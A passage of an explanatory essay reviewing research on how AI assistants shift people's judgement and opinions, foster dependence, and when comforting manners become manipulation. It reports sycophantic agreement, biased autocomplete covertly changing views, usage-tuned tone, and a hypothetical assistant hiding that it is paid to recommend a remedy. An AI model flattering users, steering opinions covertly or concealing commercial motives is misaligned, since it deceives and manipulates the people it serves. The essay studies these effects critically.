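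The evidence that ChatGPT made people more overconfident is mixed. In the first experiment, average confidence exceeded the percentage of correct answers by about 26 points with ChatGPT and 20 without it, which suggests that ChatGPT increased overconfidence. In the experiment with pay and feedback, where people rated each answer separately, the gap was about 26 points with ChatGPT and 25 without it, so confidence rose roughly in line with average accuracy. But people in that experiment were about as confident when ChatGPT had misled them as when it had helped, which is a problem for anybody who relies on a feeling of certainty to decide what to check.

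The choice of puzzles also limits what the experiments can show about intuition. Shaw and Nave picked problems on which intuition usually misleads, and ChatGPT's wrong answers were the ones intuition suggests. Suppose someone thinks "10 cents", asks ChatGPT and reads "10 cents". That person counts as following a faulty AI, even though it only confirmed what they already believed. People working alone got 54 of every 100 puzzles wrong, and people with a faulty ChatGPT got 68 or 69 wrong. That difference of about 14 is a better guide than the 80 percent who followed ChatGPT to how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

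When ChatGPT was correct, it replaced a bad intuition with a good answer. The experiments include no case where the AI contradicts a reliable intuition, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a baby is ill when the software reports nothing wrong. Whether people give up well-founded intuitions as readily as their intuitions about puzzles is still unknown.

"Surrender" is also an interpretation of what people did. When people consulted ChatGPT and it was wrong, they followed it 73 percent of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrendering, and found the right answer anyway 20 percent of the time, which they counted as offloading. But someone who followed a wrong answer might have read the explanation carefully and still been fooled. The experiments mainly measured chat use, accuracy and confidence, and we can't tell from these measures whether people mistook ChatGPT's reasoning for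 their own.

Some further evidence suggests that AI advice reduces people's awareness of what they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who get AI advice are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. If the man with the tight chest had thought "I don't know what this is," he might have called a doctor.

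### Learning an AI's bias

People who only adopt an AI's answers can go back to their own judgement when they stop using it, but an AI that retrains their judgement affects what they think before they ask. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether AI can retrain people in this way, using snap judgements, which are much closer to intuition than puzzles are. They showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were sadder.

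The first 50 participants were slightly biased and called 53 percent of the groups sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, calling 65 percent of new groups sad. This happened because the answers were inconsistent, so a program could predict them more accurately by giving the more common answer more often.

A new set of 50 people then judged groups of faces by themselves and called 49.9 percent sad, so they had almost no bias overall. In each of the next 300 rounds, they answered, saw the program's answer and could change theirs. When the program disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time.

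The answers people gave before seeing the program's judgment also shifted. They called 51 percent of the groups sad in the first block of rounds and 61 percent in the last. They could not have been copying the program, because it had not yet answered, so they had picked up its bias and were applying it themselves.

Another 50 people did the same task but saw other people's answers instead of the program's, and did not become more biased. To find out why, Glickman and Sharot swapped the labels. People who saw the program's answers but believed they came from a person went from answering "sad" 50.5 percent of the time to 55.3 percent. People who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI went from 49.0 to 54.6 percent. So it seems that both the program's stronger, more consistent bias and people's respect for AI contributed.

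The participants may have been learning in a reasonable way. Nobody told them the correct answers, so if they assumed the program was better at the task than they were, its answers were the best information they had. The same process can also improve people's judgement. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was going to the right. After they practised with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points, again on estimates they made before seeing its answer.

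A biased algorithm, which overestimated the percentage by about 25 points, raised people's own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. This increase is small compared with the algorithm's bias, but each person used the algorithm for only 30 rounds. When 50 other people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks, their average overestimate was 5.0 points and grew over time.

Glickman and Sharot also asked participants how much each algorithm had influenced them. Participants reported more influence from the accurate algorithm than from the biased one, although both had changed their judgements by about the same amount. They may have noticed some of the biased algorithm's influence, but they underestimated it, even though it made their judgements worse. One plausible reason is that people look for influence in the advice they remember finding useful.

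In the faces and dots experiments, the AI kept giving its answers while people's judgement was changing, so these results can't show whether the change would last without it. An experiment with the image generator Stable Diffusion tested people after they had stopped seeing the AI's output. Researchers showed participants six faces at a time, of men and women from three racial groups, and asked which person was most likely to be a financial manager. The participants then saw Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of them White men, and repeated the task. They now chose White men more often, while people who had seen abstract patterns instead did not. The effect outlasted the pictures, but the test came soon afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasted until the following week.

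The AI in these experiments had no personality and gave only a verdict, a number or a picture. People learned from its flawed output because it was consistent and because they thought the AI knew something.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Moral and political opinions are usually more deliberate than snap judgements about faces, but people also feel that these opinions are their own. In a 2023 study by Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and their colleagues, people wrote about a public issue with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and their own opinions moved towards that side. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants did not notice the assistant's bias or realise that it was influencing them. Naaman said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

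The group then ran two larger experiments with 2,582 people. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) first described them, and *Science Advances* published them in March 2026. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. As they typed, the assistant suggested completions that favoured one position.

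In a survey after the task, people's attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Most participants were again unaware of the bias. They could see every suggestion but thought the suggestions were reasonable and did not connect them with any change in their own views.

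Warnings did not help here either, whether the researchers told people about the bias before they wrote or afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that the result surprised her, because both methods had protected people from misinformation in earlier research. Together with the banner experiment, this makes it doubtful that knowing what the AI is doing would be enough for people to keep their original views.

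It is less clear why suggestions work so well. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that they changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to people writing the biased view themselves, since putting a view into your own words can make you believe it. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. If that is right, writing the words can't be the whole explanation. Repeatedly seeing one side's arguments may make them come to mind more easily, or crowd out arguments the writer would otherwise have thought of.

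The survey shows that the change outlasted the suggestions, at least for a short time. In 2023 the researchers still wanted to find out how long it lasts. In research by Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions that AI models changed through open argument had mostly drifted back after five to ten months. An opinion that someone believes they reached alone might last longer because they have no reason to question where it came from, or it might fade as soon as they write with a different tool. Someone who uses the same assistant every day would get new suggestions before the effect of the old ones could wear off.

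### Where warmth comes in

An AI can change a person's judgement in all of these ways without being warm. Approval made people feel more justified whether the AI sounded friendly or mechanical. People accepted wrong answers to puzzles from a chatbot that offered only a short explanation, and they learned a bias from a program whose only responses were "more sad" and "more happy". Retraining depends mainly on repetition, and an autocomplete tool can provide plenty of it.

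Warmth could still strengthen some of these effects. Shaw and Nave did not vary their chatbot's manner, but they found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the quiz about man-eating animals, people also agreed more with a chatbot's mistakes when it was warm.

Training the Oxford researchers' models to be warmer also made them more likely to agree with users. Users would respond well to the agreement, but would probably credit the assistant's kindness or good sense.

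An AI has more chances to change how people judge things if they come back to it more often. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval from the AI made people about 13 percent more willing to return. A friendly style made no significant difference to that either.

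## Do people come to depend on a comforting AI?

Someone may want to return to an AI after a pleasant chat because they enjoyed it, just as people go back to a café they like. Wanting to return is therefore not enough to show dependence. To tell whether someone has become dependent, researchers have to follow them over time and see whether they still want to return after the chats stop benefiting them.

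### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the desire to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, so someone who gets bored with a television series stops watching it. But wanting can persist after liking fades. A smoker may crave cigarettes they no longer enjoy much, and a gambler may keep playing long after it has stopped being fun. This is a warning sign because losing the pleasure would normally end the habit.

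Enjoying an AI less over time is not a bad sign by itself. Excitement fades in good marriages and friendships too, while the attachment deepens and both people benefit. To tell whether people depend on an AI, researchers therefore need to know whether they enjoy it less, whether they want it just as much or more, and whether they get anything from it that justifies wanting it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, measured all of this in a month-long trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). A third of the 2,028 British adults who signed up had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4 percent did so daily. Far more of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT than apps made for companionship.

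### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues needed versions of the same AI that differed in how hard they tried to form a bond with people. They started with Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download. When such a model reads text, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, called activations, and processes them in a series of layers before it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one of these layers:

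steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At +1, the researchers add the whole vector and the model becomes strongly relationship-seeking. It jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had personal experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and shows signs of caring about the user. At −1, they subtract the vector and the model becomes cold and formal. At 0, they leave the model unchanged.

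To find the vector, the researchers had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely.

They could have used written instructions instead of steering, but users can easily override those. When simulated users asked the AI mid-conversation to behave like a close friend or like a tool, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than 0.25 points, although this test used slightly stronger steering than the trial did. The unsteered model also shifted easily, so the trial's main comparison is between the positive and negative settings.

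The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37 percent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 percent at +1.5. The trial therefore can't show whether people became attached to the AI's friendliness or to its agreement with them. This limitation matters because in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approval affected people strongly and a friendly style made little difference.

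### Four weeks of conversations

The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five settings, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. Participants talked to their AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of them discussed personal subjects such as health and relationships, and the other half debated British government policy. Half also had an AI that remembered their earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 continued to the end.

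Another 1,506 people talked to one of the AI versions only once and answered more questions about a month later. This group helps show which effects need repeated contact. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many, so differences between the two studies may have other causes.

After each conversation, people rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. Every Friday they also answered questions about their attachment to it. The table shows how much higher the relationship-seeking versions scored on average than the relationship-avoiding ones.

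| What people rated from 0 to 100 | Lead of the relationship-seeking versions (points) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Relying on it or wishing to discuss problems with it | 2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
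| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI more and felt closer to it, but the difference in how helpful they found it could easily be chance.

They also grew less impressed with it. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagingness than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Only about half of this change came from declining enjoyment of the relationship-seeking versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or about 3 points over the month. The rest came from the relationship-avoiding versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points per conversation as people got used to them.

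Meanwhile, people's sadness about parting from the AI, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all versions. Feeling understood and connected fell by 1.7 points per week. Both changes were steeper with relationship-seeking versions. So people found it harder to leave an AI that they felt understood them less, as one would expect if how much they wanted the AI no longer matched how much they liked it.

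The evidence for growing attachment is weaker than it looks because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks, they would be talking to the AI again on Monday, but in the fourth the conversations were over for good. People may have been sadder because of this, without having become more attached. The steeper rise for relationship-seeking versions is harder to explain this way, but it was only just statistically significant.

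Kirk and colleagues also wanted evidence that didn't depend on questionnaires, so they let participants spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their AI at the end of the study. Forty-four percent did. They scored 66 for separation distress, compared with 36 for those who left without saying goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single one.

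Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. Many also said goodbye to the coldest version, so overall people were not reliably more likely to do so with the relationship-seeking versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16 percent felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5 percent for any other version.

The result for future companionship is more convincing. People who spent a month with a relationship-seeking AI said they were more likely to seek AI companionship later, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial answers. The researchers found no such effect a month after a single conversation. But people reported only their intentions, and nobody checked whether they acted on them. Attendance doesn't show whether they did, because the researchers paid people to take part.

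### What people gained

People felt about 2.5 points better right after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one. This benefit shrank over the month and didn't lead to better scores on established questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which people completed before and after the trial.

The researchers combined these questionnaires into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. The estimated effect on social health was 0.04 standard deviations, which could have been chance. With so many participants, the trial would probably have found any sizeable benefit or harm that appeared within a month.

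This compares a friendlier AI with a colder one, so it doesn't show whether talking to an AI is better than not talking to one. The group that had only one conversation allows a rough comparison. People who discussed personal matters with the AI for a month ended with about the same emotional health as that group, while those who debated policy ended with slightly better emotional health. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations did people no direct harm but took time from something more useful. But this relies on comparing groups that the researchers had not formed at random.

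### How many people became dependent?

Averages can hide a small number of badly affected people, so Kirk and colleagues looked at each person's trend over the month and sorted participants into four groups.

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liked the AI more and wanted it more | 45.2% |
| Liked it less and wanted it less | 18.1% |
| Liked it more but did not want it more | 13.8% |
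| Liked it less but wanted it more | 23.0% |

The researchers describe the last group, nearly a quarter of people, as showing signals of dependency formation. But if everyone's ratings had drifted up or down at random, about a quarter would have landed in each group, so the result doesn't show that these people became dependent on an AI within a month. A person could also be in this group because their ratings changed slightly, without any trouble in their life.

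Comparing versions of the AI is more informative, because random drift should affect all of them equally. Liking the AI less but wanting it more was more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI than among those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 4 people in every 100. The difference was about 9 in every 100 when the relationship-seeking AI also discussed personal matters and the relationship-avoiding AI discussed politics.

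Based on these figures, emotional conversation with a warm AI seems to raise the risk for a minority of people. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk, which makes a statistically significant result easier to get than testing for a change in either direction. This matters little for the combination because its effect was strong, but the evidence for relationship-seeking alone was weaker.

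### A moderate dose had the strongest effect

People found the AI most engaging, felt most attached to it and most wanted AI companionship in future when its relationship-seeking was set to λ = 0.5. At full strength, the AI became less appealing. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. An AI that describes its childhood or displays strong emotions may put people off for a similar reason.

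This is hardly reassuring, because ordinary assistants are not far from the middle of the dial. The researchers gave 100 test messages to each of 100 models that companies released from 2023 to 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The average score rose by 0.95 points per year. The typical model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28, which is slightly closer to the most attractive setting in the trial than to the unsteered Llama.

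That comparison is limited because an AI did the scoring, based on only one reply to each message, so a model that becomes friendlier the more someone uses it could score too low. Companies have also changed their models since then, and OpenAI's updates have sometimes made its models warmer and sometimes less warm. Still, the result is a reason to think that moderate levels of warmth matter more in practice than the extremes.

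It also helps explain why developers might choose a manner that people tire of. If they compare versions after one conversation, they will see the 11-point lead but not its later decline, or how people warm to a more reserved assistant. A company that trains its models on immediate reactions, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings in 2025, could therefore overestimate how much its users want a friendlier AI.

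### Loneliness

Other experiments have found a clear benefit from AI company. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas, Stefano Puntoni and two colleagues, describes five studies of apps that offer artificial conversation partners, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* explains. The researchers found signs in user reviews that the apps eased loneliness, and in an experiment, talking to an AI companion relieved it about as well as interacting with another person.

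This is compatible with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, since a conversation can relieve someone's loneliness for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. The relief is still worth having, but it becomes a problem if someone relies on it instead of building relationships that would help for longer.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers asked participants to have a conversation of at least five minutes every day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

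On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

The differences between light and heavy users were more worrying. Participants averaged about 5 minutes per day, but one averaged nearly 28. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end, socialised less, were more emotionally dependent on it and had more symptoms of compulsive use. The researchers accounted for people's scores on the same measures early in the study, so this doesn't simply mean that lonely people used ChatGPT more from the beginning.

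Heavy use still may not have caused the loneliness, because the researchers did not assign people to spend more or less time with ChatGPT. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. A trial that randomly limited some people's use could separate these explanations.

The effects of the different voices are uncertain too. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice were slightly less dependent than those who typed, after adjusting for time spent. But people spent more time with the voices, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive one and 4.4 with text. If a voice encourages longer use, and longer use increases dependence, adjusting for time would hide part of the voice's effect.

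Research that pools many studies leaves the same question open. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an analysis of 21 papers that found loneliness and chatbot use were linked in both directions. Heavy users can be lonelier than light users even when a chatbot makes everyone who uses it less lonely. Suppose lonely people score 3 on a loneliness scale and others score 2, and using a chatbot lowers everyone's score by 0.1. If 60 percent of heavy users are lonely but only 20 percent of light users are, the heavy users will average 2.5 and the light users 2.1.

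### Less time for other people

A comforting AI might also affect how much people want to see each other. Shaphali Gupta of the Indian Institute of Management Kozhikode and her colleagues Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria studied this in chatbots that imitate emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise and respond to feelings. PsyPost reported their research under the headline *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*.

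Such a trade-off is plausible, because a person who already feels better has less reason to ring a friend. But the evidence from the longer trials is much too weak to justify the word "destroy". Kirk and colleagues found no measurable loss of social health after a month with a relationship-seeking AI. Fang and colleagues found that heavy users socialised less, but can't say whether the heavy use or the reduced socialising came first.

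People may also comfort their friends less if they think an AI can do it. In *Go Cry to Gpt* (2026), Shastry and Gray report four studies in which people who thought AI was capable of empathy were more willing to leave comforting someone to ChatGPT. They asked fewer empathic questions and spent less time consoling others. This is a brief conference abstract, so the finding needs fuller publication. But it suggests that a person could come to rely on an AI partly because the people around them comfort them less, regardless of what that person wants.

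Most research is too short to show how such changes develop. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review by Pi and Hunter of 17 studies that followed users of AI companions over time. Most of the studies only compared the beginning with the end, and few tracked changes in between. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish someone who became steadily more dependent from someone who got very involved for two weeks and then lost interest.

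### When the comfort changes or disappears

Researchers can't ethically make people dependent on an AI and then take it away, but companies sometimes do something similar when they update their products. De Freitas and his colleagues studied two such updates, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*. In February 2023, the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay from its chatbots after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which many users found colder than GPT-4o.

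The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products and compared the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent for Replika and from 20 to 33 percent for ChatGPT. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had turned into someone else.

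Some of these people may have been in serious distress. Among posts that expressed the loss of an attachment, about 20 percent on the Replika forum and 15 percent on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "suicide". These figures come from word counts, not from examining the people who posted, so they are not rates of illness.

Any unpopular update will produce complaints, and people with complaints are more likely to post. Forum members also tend to be keen users, so the rise in negative posts is weak evidence of how the average user felt. The way people described the change is better evidence of attachment. They said that somebody had gone, which customers don't usually say when a spreadsheet program loses a feature.

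*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that these reactions arise because users form an idea of who their companion is from its most distinctive features. They can accept small changes, but if an update alters several of these features at once, they may conclude that the original companion no longer exists. This would explain why a technically better model can upset people. The paper also describes a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions in which expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse when users had less support through the change.

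Replika users seem to be particularly attached. Harvard D3 reports research in which they rated their AI companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. This fits the larger reaction on the Replika forum. But the GPT-5 reaction shows that some people also become attached to a product that isn't sold as a companion.

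People also grieve for things that were good for them, so grief is not proof of dependence. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient. He is concerned that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product. This can happen even to someone who was using the AI sensibly and benefiting from it.

How people act after an AI companion changes or disappears may reveal more about whether they depended on it. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of such cases. It notes that some users then avoid all chatbots, while others export their old conversations, write down the companion's personality and try to recreate it on another service. Trying to recreate a companion is a strong sign of wanting, though it could also be a reasonable effort to recover something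 that helped.

### Is it addiction?

Saying that people are addicted to AI is a stronger claim than saying they are attached to it, because addiction involves a loss of control and serious consequences. The World Health Organization's diagnosis of gaming disorder, for example, requires that a person can't control their gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and continues despite the harm, usually for at least 12 months. A four-week trial is too short to show that pattern in AI use.

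Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists as a distinct problem, because earlier research provides too little evidence that people suffer negative consequences or struggle to function normally. Without such evidence, researchers could mistake ordinary use of a popular tool for a disorder. People who use their phones for maps, messages and banking may also feel anxious without them, but most of those people aren't ill.

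Dependence is hard to measure partly because the questionnaires often come from research on other technologies. The scoping review on mental health harms notes that questions about craving or withdrawal may not separate emotional dependence from practical need. One person may feel uneasy when ChatGPT goes down because they miss its company, and another because they have a report due in an hour. Both would get a high score, but only the first depends on the AI for comfort.

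Researchers also disagree about attachment. *Human-AI attachment* explains that, in the classic sense, people turn to an attachment figure for comfort when distressed, feel confident enough to explore the world because of that support, try to stay close to the figure, and become upset when separated from it. Kirk and colleagues directly measured distress at separation. But their participants talked to the AI on a schedule, so the trial can't show whether they would have sought it out when something went wrong, or whether it gave them the confidence to do other things.

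Yet some definitions treat attachment and addiction as almost the same. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* mentions one that describes addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment combined with difficulty stopping. A person could meet the first half of that definition while using the AI for only ten minutes a day.

The psychiatrist Tamás Treuer and the psychologist Adrienne Incze still think a framework based on addiction is useful. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026), they argue that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people by reinforcing harmful beliefs, and in rare cases may contribute to psychosis. Their article is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations, so it gives reason to investigate such cases but can't show how often they occur.

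The most detailed reply to the sceptics is *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. The researchers presented it at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers, according to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

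Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The most common, in 109 entries, was that chatbots dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour. Another 45 entries described failed attempts to cut down, and 38 described bad feelings when the person couldn't use a chatbot. One user kept deleting the app and reinstalling it, had lost interest in old hobbies and felt that only chatting relieved the stress.

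The sceptics asked for evidence of harm to everyday life, and 63 of the 334 entries (19 percent) described chatbot use that interfered with other activities. Among entries that mentioned a symptom, the share was 32 percent. These accounts make it hard to deny that some people suffer such harm. They don't show how common it is, because Shen and colleagues searched specifically for people who wrote about addiction. No clinician examined these people or checked whether another condition, such as depression, better explained their difficulties.

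The researchers sorted many of the cases into three types. In the largest, 125 people became absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. Some of them had struggled with excessive daydreaming before they used a chatbot. Another 86 people had formed emotional bonds with a chatbot as a friend, partner or source of support. Only 13 were hooked on asking questions and exploring ideas.

Comfort seems most important among the 86 people with emotional bonds. Thirteen entries connected a chatbot's agreeableness with this kind of use, including one from a person with low self-esteem who liked having someone to praise them at any hour. Another user cried over the time they had spent on something imaginary. They kept chatting because it felt good, but eventually they were lonely again. This is close to what Kirk and colleagues were looking for, but much more severe than any of their average results.

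Shen and colleagues think the underlying attraction is the "AI Genie", their term for the ability to get exactly what one wants with almost no effort. If they are right, a warm manner is only part of the explanation. A less warm chatbot that wrote endless stories about a person's favourite character might be just as hard to stop using. Many of the cases involved apps built for roleplay rather than ordinary assistants.

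In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues found that teenagers who gave up companion chatbots often did so after they recognised the harm, became more involved in life offline or ran into new restrictions on the platform. Such restrictions may have helped some of these teenagers quit, although a similar, sudden change left some adult Replika users grieving.

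## When does putting people at ease become manipulation?

Dependence and manipulation are separate problems, because a person may come to depend on an AI that nobody designed to keep them coming back, and an AI may manipulate someone in a single conversation they soon forget. Whether a comforting manner is manipulative depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about.

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion (giving someone reasons) and coercion (leaving them no acceptable choice). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people could reasonably call manipulative. A warm AI could use several of them, such as charming someone into wanting to please it, making them doubt their own judgement, or putting them in a mood that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. But some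 influence that uses neither reasons nor coercion is innocent. For example, few people would call it manipulative to dress up for a job interview to make a good impression.

Three imaginary AI assistants can help to compare the main theories. Each is talking to a woman who has slept badly since her divorce.

The straightforward assistant tells her that weeks of bad sleep would wear anyone down, then explains accurately what usually helps and when she should see a doctor. Its developer chose the kind tone because upset people take in advice more easily when they feel at ease.

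The usage-tuned assistant gives her the same reply, but its developer tried hundreds of tones and kept the one that brought the most people back the next day.

Suppose an AI assistant has given a woman kind, accurate advice for a month. Then, in the same caring tone, it says it would love her to try a particular herbal remedy. It doesn't mention that the manufacturer pays the assistant's developer for every sale. The remedy works no better than a cheaper one.

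### Influence that people don't notice

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They say online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions. It can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to run their own life.

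The argument for this view starts from the idea that people can allow for influence only if they know about it. A shopper who realises that a salesman is flattering him can discount the flattery, or enjoy it and buy the car anyway, and either way the decision is his. If he doesn't realise, he can't take the flattery into account, and he may later feel that somebody else made the decision for him.

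The selling assistant clearly manipulates the woman by this definition, because she thinks it recommends the remedy for her sake and can't easily find out about the payment. The usage-tuned assistant is a harder case. If she thinks it is kind because the developer wanted to help her, she is unaware of the real reason, but if she assumes that every app is designed to bring her back, the influence is at least partly open.

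Even the straightforward assistant might count as manipulative, depending on what has to be hidden for influence to be manipulation. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way a machine produced the message. The Google experiments suggested that users rarely identify warmth as an influence on them, so if a hidden mechanism were enough, almost any pleasant manner would be manipulative.

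Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer this with the example of a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet. Someone who sees it knows roughly why it is there, even without knowing anything about the psychology of disgust. The woman likewise understands well enough why an assistant would speak kindly to a tired person, and she is right about the straightforward assistant.

A more serious objection is that some manipulation happens in the open. Parents know what a teenager wants when he nags them for a new phone. Klenk's example is an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, which can be manipulative even if the buyers know the trick. He also thinks the definition puts too much burden on victims. If manipulation ends as soon as people see through it, the obvious remedy is to teach them to be more alert instead of stopping the manipulator.

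In the experiment with warning banners, telling people about a chatbot's flattery had no significant effect on how right they felt. If the banner brought the influence into the open, then by this definition the manipulation had stopped, even though the flattery still affected people. A defender of the definition could reply that people read the banner but still didn't notice the influence in their own conversation. If so, putting up a banner doesn't clear a company of manipulation.

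### Influence that leads people into mistakes

Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia's article, proposed a different theory in 1996. He argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of those ideals. Under these ideals, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and a person's attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice they face.

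This theory explains why emotional influence can be innocent. When a doctor frightens a patient about a dangerous symptom, the fear fits the facts, but it doesn't when the doctor frightens a patient about a harmless symptom to sell a scan.

By this standard, the straightforward assistant does not manipulate the woman, because she ends up as reassured as the facts justify. The man with the tight chest felt unwarranted relief, since nobody had ruled out a heart problem. But Noggle's definition requires an attempt to lead someone astray, so if the assistant reassured him by honest mistake, it gave him bad advice but did not manipulate him.

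The usage-tuned assistant gives the same reply as the straightforward one, so on the first night it produces the same beliefs and feelings, and Noggle's theory gives little reason to treat the two differently. This could change if the developer wants the user to believe that the assistant cares about her, or to feel an affection that only makes sense towards someone who can return it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking versions of an AI made people more inclined to see it as a friend than as a tool. Whether those people were mistaken depends on what friendship requires, which is disputed.

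The selling assistant does lead the woman into a mistake, because she falsely believes that it chose the remedy for her benefit.

Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whose standards count. Noggle argued in 1996 that what matters is what the influencer considers a mistake. Others, including Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. If the developer sincerely believed the herbal remedy was the best one available, praising it would not be manipulative by Noggle's standard, but it could be by Hanna's. Noggle's standard is also hard to apply to an AI, because it is unclear whether a language model considers anything a mistake.

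Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for this theory, since they can work without any false belief or misplaced feeling. In a newer version, from 2025, Noggle treats them as causing another kind of mistake, in which people act against their own better judgement. The woman would make this mistake if she knew she should put her phone down but kept chatting because the assistant seemed sad to see her go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether all manipulative pressure works like this.

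### Influence chosen only because it works

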